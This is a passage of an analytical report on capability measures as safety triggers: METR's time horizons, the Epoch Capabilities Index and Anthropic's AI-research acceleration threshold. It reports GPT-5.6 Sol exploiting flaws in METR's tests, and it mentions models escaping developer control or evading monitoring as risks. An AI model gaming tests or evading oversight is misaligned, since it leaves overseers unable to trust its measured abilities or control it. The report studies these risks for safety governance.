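Fitting a separate slope for each model can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its scores improve. Barry replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The perfect scores on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A trigger set at a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have fired on the original results but not on the improved ones.

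Critics disagree about whether METR's 80% horizons are too short or too long. Barry's alternative curves raise them by up to 100% for recent models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. He says that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

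Even a 50% success rate is too high a threshold for a danger that requires only one success, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. On the Opus 4.5 curve, the 20% horizon is about 52 hours and the 10% horizon about 206 hours. Both are well beyond the longest task in the suite, so they are extrapolations.

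Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task, every run had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. But a widely used model has many different opportunities, and failing at one is weaker evidence that it will fail at the next.

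If the danger begins at a success rate below 50%, testers can keep the 50% horizon and lower the threshold. Suppose the danger begins when a model has a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task. That model's 50% horizon would be only about 56 minutes on the Opus 4.5 curve, or about three hours with a slope of 0.6. In either case, a threshold of 40 hours at 50% success would trigger safeguards far too late.

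A high success rate is more suitable when one mistake would expose the model and end the attempt, or when a company wants to know whether it can leave research to agents. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### The human baselines

The human completion times behind the horizon figure come from a small group of people. HCAST, a collection of technical tasks, supplies most of the suite's tasks longer than a minute. According to Witkin's critique, 140 engineers made 563 attempts on HCAST, and METR's first paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people in one network to software engineers as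 a whole.

He also objects that METR paid the engineers by the hour, which rewarded slow work. Bonuses partly offset this, because the fastest engineer on a task earned an extra sum equal to the hourly rate times the average time everyone took. For a task that took four hours on average, at $100 an hour, the bonus would be $400. But an engineer with no hope of being fastest still had some reason to take longer.

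Kwa doesn't mention Witkin in his note, but he responds to several of the same criticisms. He concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than 25%. He thinks it matters more to treat all tasks consistently. Consistency protects the slope of the trend, but whether a model crosses a fixed threshold can still depend on the convention chosen.

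Witkin's charge that models may have seen the answers is harder to settle. He traced 35 of the HCAST task families in the first suite and found that about a third had public solutions. When Barry recalculated the horizons without public tasks, most barely changed, which partly answers the charge. However, the recalculation excluded only the 28 HCAST tasks, out of 157 in the newer suite, whose instructions and solutions METR has published. Models could have found solutions to other tasks elsewhere.

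For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert estimate rather than a measurement. Barry compared estimates with real times where both existed and found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For single human attempts, the factor was about three. These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated. The horizons of models near the limit of the suite are therefore overestimated too.

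Barry tried two corrections. First, he capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Second, he added extra noise to the task lengths and extrapolated from the change in horizon back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. He warns against relying on these exact figures, since noise could account for between 0% and 60% of the horizon.

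Leaving out failed human attempts creates an error in the opposite direction. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons that would not apply to a model. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that including these attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If METR's workers as a group were faster or slower than usual by as much as one engineer typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

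### The scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how reviewers rescored the runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test. A trigger set at 40 hours would fire at either of the two higher figures but not at 11.3 hours.

Scoring a run in which the model cheated as a failure is reasonable because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but this underestimates a model that could have done the work and took a shortcut. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding an unintended way past a check is a skill that matters for loss of control. Leaving the run out avoids both problems only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving those runs out removes its failures and inflates the horizon.

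A rule could specify one of these treatments in advance, but it would be better to fix the flaw and run the task again. METR changed or removed some flawed and easily exploited tasks when it built Time Horizon 1.1. Until testers can repeat the runs, a trigger meant to avoid misses should use the highest figure. Even then, a 40-hour threshold exceeds both the suite's longest task and METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, so the decision would depend on extrapolating the curve.

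### Errors in a trigger on level or on trend

Developers could instead set a trigger on the trend, for example to fire when the horizon's doubling time falls below three months. Errors that change every horizon by the same factor do not affect such a trigger. The table shows how many months each of the main errors would shift a trigger set on the length of the horizon, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

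| Source of error | Change in the horizon | Shift in a level trigger | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1–2 months | Small |
| Different curve, recent models | up to 35% lower | up to 2 months | Slows recent growth |
| Noise in task lengths, Opus 4.6 | 36% lower | 2 months | Slows recent growth |
| Human times all too long or too short | factor of 2.3 | 4 months | Small |
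| Scoring of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | factor of 6 to over 24 | 10 to over 16 months | Large if cheating varies between models |
| Benchmark compared with OpenAI's work, 80% success | factor of 33 | 18 months | Large if the gap grows |

Most of these errors have little effect on the long-run trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible exception is a bias that cannot be tested with the available data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the times it recorded for those tasks were too short, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows.

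Estimates of recent growth are less reliable, although a trigger based on the trend would depend on them most. Lee gives horizons of three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released six months later, which implies a doubling every three months. Barry's noise correction has little effect on models before Opus 4.5, but it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. This lengthens the doubling time to about four and a half months and lowers the estimated growth rate by a third.

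GPT-5.6 Sol would have caused even more trouble for a trigger based on the horizon's growth rate. METR published its figures for the model about four months after Opus 4.6 came out. If the horizon was 11.3 hours, it had not grown since then. If it was 71 hours, it had doubled about every seven weeks, and a trigger set at a three-month doubling time would have fired.

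## Composite indices that combine many benchmarks

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so widely because the estimate came from a single suite of tasks with an exploitable flaw. A composite index draws on many benchmarks, so a flaw in one has less effect on the overall score. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test, which aims to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks.

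### Ability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles and players can be rated on the same scale.

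A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

Epoch can use this formula to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model P took only the easy one, model R took only the hard one, and both scored 50%. Model Q took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The formula rearranges to C − D = ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the score, so Q's capability is 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. A score of 50% means that a model's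 capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so R is 30 points more capable than P.

The comparison between P and R depends entirely on Q. If Q's developer had trained Q specifically for the hard benchmark and it had scored 50% there, the two benchmarks would appear only 20 points apart. R would lose 10 points relative to P, even though nobody had retested either model.

A real index has many such links, so it depends less on any one model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind ECI, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Its program adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible.

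### Fixing the scale

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

A model at a threshold of 160 would therefore lead GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gives little information about what the model can do, let alone whether it is dangerous. Epoch AI makes the scale more concrete with a chart that converts any ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. A rule would also have to name the edition of the index, because Epoch may change the two reference models and new results can shift the scores of old models.

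Epoch now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's ability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents better-justified uncertainty estimates as a main reason for the change. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from March 2025, has an ECI of 144.6 with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers about four months of progress, which is wide enough to matter for a trigger.

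Estimates of a model's ability become less certain as its score nears the top of a benchmark. Epoch assumes that random variation in a score p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), while the curve relating ability to score has a slope of αp(1 − p) at that score. Dividing the variation by the slope gives the uncertainty in ability, which is proportional to 1/(α√(p(1 − p))). This uncertainty is 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%, and five times as large at 99%. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The strongest models matter most to a trigger, but they are also the most likely to run out of informative benchmarks.

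### Task-level indices and weighted averages

METR has its own index, MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 report. An evaluator with METR's data can also apply item response theory to individual tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian did in their reanalysis of the time horizon. Errors in human completion times then affect the results less, but the ability score is not in the time horizon's familiar unit.

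A weighted average, such as the index the company Artificial Analysis publishes, is simpler than either. Its makers choose the benchmarks, give each a weight and add up the weighted scores. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and a model's score does not change when someone tests a competitor. However, every model must take every benchmark, and no model can score above 100. Once the best models get close to 100, the makers have to bring in harder benchmarks, and a threshold set on the old version loses its meaning. An item-response index can place the harder benchmarks on the existing scale, provided enough models have taken both old and new ones.

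### The case for one dimension

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do. They chose one dimension because it was the simplest version of a largely untested method. The argument for using one dimension is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding common patterns in many measurements, measures this tendency as the share of variation that one underlying factor explains. If n benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first factor explains (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variation. For ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.8, that is 82%.

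The index's fit gives some evidence that real scores behave this way. Ho and colleagues found that their one-dimensional model explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ability on the index also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which was not part of the index's data, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough results to compare. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

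These results make a composite index attractive as an early trigger. Testers can place a new model on the scale from a handful of results and roughly predict its scores on tests it hasn't taken. They can do this before anyone has built a good test for a particular dangerous capability. If that capability usually rises with the others, a high index score is a good reason to look for it.

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing weak old models with strong new ones. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark. If the standard deviation across all models is 12 points for general ability and 6 for each specific skill, scores on any two benchmarks correlate at 144/(144 + 36) = 0.8. Among the leading models of a single year, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The correlation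 then falls to 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, and the first factor for ten benchmarks explains 28% of the variation instead of 82%.

This matters because a trigger usually has to work for models at the frontier. Ho and colleagues placed the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, on which the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. That gap is less than five months' progress, so differences in particular skills can easily outweigh differences in general ability.

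### Tests with more than one dimension

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tests whether one dimension is enough. It estimates four abilities for each model and includes human groups, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers. The four abilities are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "Legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. The lab chose these names based on the benchmarks that depend most on each ability.

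Four dimensions predicted held-out scores much better than one, by about 1,000 ± 33 units on the lab's measure of accuracy. Some of this advantage probably comes from including human groups. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't fit both patterns, so the result is weaker evidence about differences between AI models.

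The data also favour more than one dimension but do not establish that four is the right number. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program found two different sets of abilities. To get a consistent set, the lab had to assume that expert groups were at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that newer models in a family usually improve on older ones. All the runs then agreed on the four abilities, though four of the ten still placed the human groups differently on agentic tasks. With three dimensions, the results were unstable even under these assumptions.

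Some of the variation that a single index leaves unexplained reflects differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The team sees this as weak evidence that Anthropic has focused more on code and Google more on tasks that combine text with images. Testing conditions also add variation, because outside sources often give different models different software tools for the same benchmark.

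Epoch's formula treats all these departures from the expected score as noise. That is sensible for estimating general ability, since one surprising result shouldn't move the index much. For a safeguard, though, the surprising result may be the most important one. If a model did far better than expected at evading monitoring, its ECI would barely rise.

### Epoch's study of acceleration

An index can also show whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and compared how well they predicted results up to six months after the data used to fit them.

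Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted any single measure about as well, so the study does not establish a precise growth rate.

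The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models tested on it had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasised. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models with reinforcement learning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised the same concern about Anthropic's internal index, AECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

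The three positive results are less independent than they look. ECI and the mathematics index both draw on FrontierMath, and ECI closely tracks the time horizon. WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in ECI, but it apparently didn't accelerate when the index did.

Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improve by 6 ECI points a year. At that rate, safeguards that take eight months to build need a buffer of about 4 points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, they need about 9. Neither buffer gives the intended lead time if the ability to evade oversight has improved at a different rate from programming and mathematics.

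### Equal means and unequal danger

The earlier example of a misleading average extends to four capabilities. Suppose loss of control requires a score of at least 60 on each.

| Profile | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 90, 90, 90, 30 | 75 | 30 | no |
| Even | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | yes |

A trigger based on the mean treats the two models alike, although only the one with even scores is dangerous. Differences this large occur in real work. The OpenAI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% in launching them, so the mean of 57% is 22 points away from either score.

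An item-response index can do worse than the plain mean. Suppose the four benchmarks have the same difficulty and noise and a slope of 0.1. By Epoch's formula, scoring 90% instead of 75% on a benchmark implies 11 points more ability, and scoring 30% instead of 75% implies 19.5 points less. The uneven model is therefore 11 points ahead on three benchmarks and 19.5 behind on the fourth, an average lead of 3.4 points. With Epoch's way of handling noise, the lead would be about three points. A cut-off between the two models' index scores would flag the uneven model, which is harmless, and miss the dangerous one.

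Giving the weak capability more weight would solve the problem for this pair, but no fixed set of weights can rank the even model above every harmless model that scores 30 on one capability and 90 on the other three. Four weights that add up to 100% must include at least one of 25% or less. A model that scores 30 on the capability with that weight will have a weighted mean of at least 75, as high as the even model's.

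A more fundamental statistical difficulty than choosing the weights is that, in most indices, strength in one skill can compensate for weakness in another. The Policy Lab also tried a version of its model in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the program could not find a stable solution. This does not show that dangerous capabilities can compensate for each other, because the data were too sparse to fit that version. A developer can still set a separate threshold for each capability without fitting such a model.

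### Weights as judgements about risk

People who build a weighted average choose the weights openly, but the weights in an item-response index are harder to see because they follow from the choice of benchmarks and the fitted slopes. Near its own difficulty, a benchmark's influence on a model's score grows with the square of its slope. With equal noise, ARC-AGI would have (0.21/0.08)² = 6.9 times as much influence as WeirdML. This is because ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply, not because Epoch judged abstract puzzles to be more important than unusual programming problems. How sharply a benchmark separates models has no necessary connection with how much harm they could do.

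The number of benchmarks in each field has a similar effect. If nine of ten equally influential benchmarks measured mathematics and programming and one measured the ability to evade monitoring, a 30-point jump in evasion would raise the index by only 3 points. At the recent rate of growth, ordinary progress raises the index that much in less than three months.

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy for the best models. These criteria are good for tracking general progress, but they don't include relevance to loss of control. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and a regulator could commission one for skills such as hacking, self-replication and evading oversight. Its designers would have to decide how much extra hacking ability makes up for weakness at evasion. Benchmark correlations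 could not settle that question, because they show how skills occur together in existing models, not which combinations are dangerous.

The choice between a single index and a capability profile matters most for specialised models. Epoch warns that a model can be very capable in its own field and still score low on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A system trained mainly to break into computer networks might therefore stay well below an ECI threshold, even if its hacking ability alone justified stronger security.

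## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold and the slope of an index

Anthropic provides the clearest case so far of a composite index bearing on a safeguard decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of its own successors. This threshold concerns how fast capabilities grow, regardless of their level. To judge whether the company has crossed it, Anthropic and METR have looked at the slope of AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

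Faster progress makes loss of control more likely because dangerous capabilities can arrive with little warning, and because each new model may start helping to build the next before anyone has finished checking it.

### Two years of progress in one

According to Anthropic's public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company split its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the combined growth of computing power and efficiency.

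In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that level would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Because it could no longer measure the trigger well, Anthropic had already adopted something close to this safeguard by promising a report on sabotage risks for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

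Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect two weeks later, described the acceleration threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean two things. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold requires AI to double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers.

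The two readings lead to very different answers. Kwa (2026), giving his own view and not METR's, started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was no worse or wordier than before, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. On the productivity reading, Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold by mid-2026.

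Aggregate progress rises more slowly than productivity because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort when computing power is fixed. Doubling every researcher's output would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress would take four times the output. The true relationship could be even weaker. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

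Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold now triggers two kinds of safeguards, which Anthropic plans to have in place by the time it reaches that point. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) One safeguard is security that makes the models harder to steal, and the other is monitoring of all of the company's internal AI development. Anthropic also made clear in April that it can still pause development even where the policy does not require it.

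### Fitting two lines

To calculate a slope ratio, an analyst plots each model's index score against its date and chooses a breakpoint. One straight line goes through the models before that date and another through the models after it. If the lines rise by b₁ and b₂ points a year, the slope ratio is

r = b₂ / b₁.

A ratio of 2 means the index gained as many points in one recent year as in two earlier years. The index's arbitrary zero point and unit do not affect this ratio.

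The ratio still depends heavily on the choice of breakpoint. In April 2026, Anthropic reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 for Claude Mythos Preview. The highest came from a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, with growth of 15.7 points a year before it and 67.4 after.

A line fitted over such a short period is very sensitive to a single score. If it is fitted to two models two months apart, an error of 3 points in one score changes the slope by 18 points a year and the ratio by about 1.1. If the models are a year apart, the same error changes the ratio by only 0.2. An analyst who tries many breakpoints and reports the steepest result will also tend to find acceleration where there is none.

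Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview jump to human research rather than to AI speeding up the company's work. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored close to the old trend. A single large jump and a lasting change of pace look alike until later models are released, so a rule that fired at a ratio of 2 could have fired in April and appeared mistaken soon afterwards.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd offered several explanations for the jump. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic could also have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. A developer cannot keep making increases of that size. The jump could also have come from general skill at carrying out tasks or from AI helping with the research, and either could have made the faster pace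 last.

Anthropic's later system cards, which report its tests of each model, suggested a more lasting change. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, according to Infobae.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR had been pressing Anthropic for better evidence since the spring. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR agreed with this conclusion, mainly because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field supported it. But METR disagreed with Anthropic's case for the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options,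 and had counted one missing response as a negative one.

METR also objected that the risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it. METR kept this objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, although it no longer had complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence. In both versions, METR asked for more leading indicators, which would show a change in pace earlier.

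METR staff then spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

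METR estimates a slope ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) for AECI, with the breakpoint at October 2025. This is higher than the estimate for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that the public models alone were still compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

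Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). After also considering evidence other than AECI, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, and the team had significant disagreements.

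### Whether faster growth on the index is faster progress

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report that METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work that is hard to grade. But METR also saw signs that AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

Lewis's objection that capability scales lack units of constant size also applies to the slope ratio. If the breakpoint fell at 150 and each point above it represented only half as much real improvement as a point below it, a measured ratio of 1.9 would mean no acceleration. If the higher points represented more improvement than the lower ones, the true acceleration would be greater than 1.9.

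When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, which raises a further doubt. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its apparent acceleration is partly an artefact. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be the better guide. The public data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

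### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez said that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

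This estimate matters because the threshold requires AI to cause the doubling. If the old rate of progress was 1, the current rate is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would have been 1.18. AI has then multiplied the rate by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. At the same share, AI would have doubled the rate only if the current rate were about 2.7 times the old one, which is near the top of METR's interval.

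That calculation assumes that progress without AI would have been somewhat faster than the old trend. Nobody can observe that rate, and whether the threshold was crossed depends on it. METR points out that improvements normally get harder to find, so progress without AI could also have slowed. If it had fallen to 0.9 of the old rate, AI would have multiplied it by 2.1, which crosses the threshold.

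Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure, the share of AI research that AI performs. This would give better evidence about the cause than a benchmark trend. It would still not show how much the work contributed, because a model could run many routine experiments that hardly change the rate of progress.

### How long it will last

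A slope estimate is an average over the period since the breakpoint, so it can differ from the current growth rate. If growth had risen steadily over the year from its old rate, a fitted slope of 1.9 times the old one would mean that growth ended the year at 2.8 times the old rate. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further recently, and gives this as one reason its estimate might be too low. If the acceleration had instead been concentrated in late 2025, the current rate could be lower than the average.

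METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

If the faster pace lasts, a buffer designed for eight months of lead time on the old trend gives only 4.2 months (8/1.9), or between 2.9 and 5.3 months over METR's interval. Tracking the slope is therefore useful even when a trigger depends on the level of capability, because a developer can move its other thresholds earlier when growth speeds up.

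### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold

In a statement that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. METR's best estimate of about two supports her view, since the policy's figure is two.

The comparison is less exact because METR measured the earlier rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its own models cannot supply that baseline, and different ways of filling the gap lead to different conclusions.

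| Comparison | Factor | At least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI growth since October 2025, against its earlier trend | 1.9 | uncertain (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, counting only AI's estimated contribution | about 1.6 | no |
| The same period, with all developers' models included | 1.4 | no |
| Growth of the best models on ECI since September 2024, against models without reasoning | 2.3 | yes |

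The last row uses Epoch AI's figures of 14 and 6 points a year. The slower rate may be closer to the pace in the policy's baseline years. A rule based only on the ratio of the two rates would have been triggered, even though the difference reflects the arrival of reasoning models rather than AI doing research.

Anthropic's account changed over the autumn. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration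 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning threshold should be crossed while risk is still low. But Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, and Anthropic gave readers little of that early warning when it described an estimate of 1.97 as less than two.

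Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that material had been redacted. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, particularly because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

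This defence is reasonable for the research methods. It is weaker for the size of the acceleration, which governments need to know to estimate how much time they have. An independent reviewer with full access could confirm that a threshold had been crossed without publishing the methods, but other experts still could not test the reviewer's reasoning.

McCandlish also promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood against its policy. Anthropic made a formal determination first, in a filing for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to state that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

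One day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. This matters for the design of a trigger, because the rate of progress depends on the whole company, including its staff, computers and unreleased models, so testing one model at a time cannot establish it. Acting on a forecast also gave Anthropic the kind of buffer that Karnofsky recommends, but this meant relying on a judgement that no published score can confirm. The company does not appear to have published the promised report since.

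## Uneven capability profiles and what a headline number leaves out

A model's capability profile is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from a typical human's. For example, a person who can write a complex program can normally also remember last week's conversation, but a model may be able to do only one. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast applied mainly to well-specified tasks. Other skills may have grown more slowly, and an index built from benchmarks would hide the difference.

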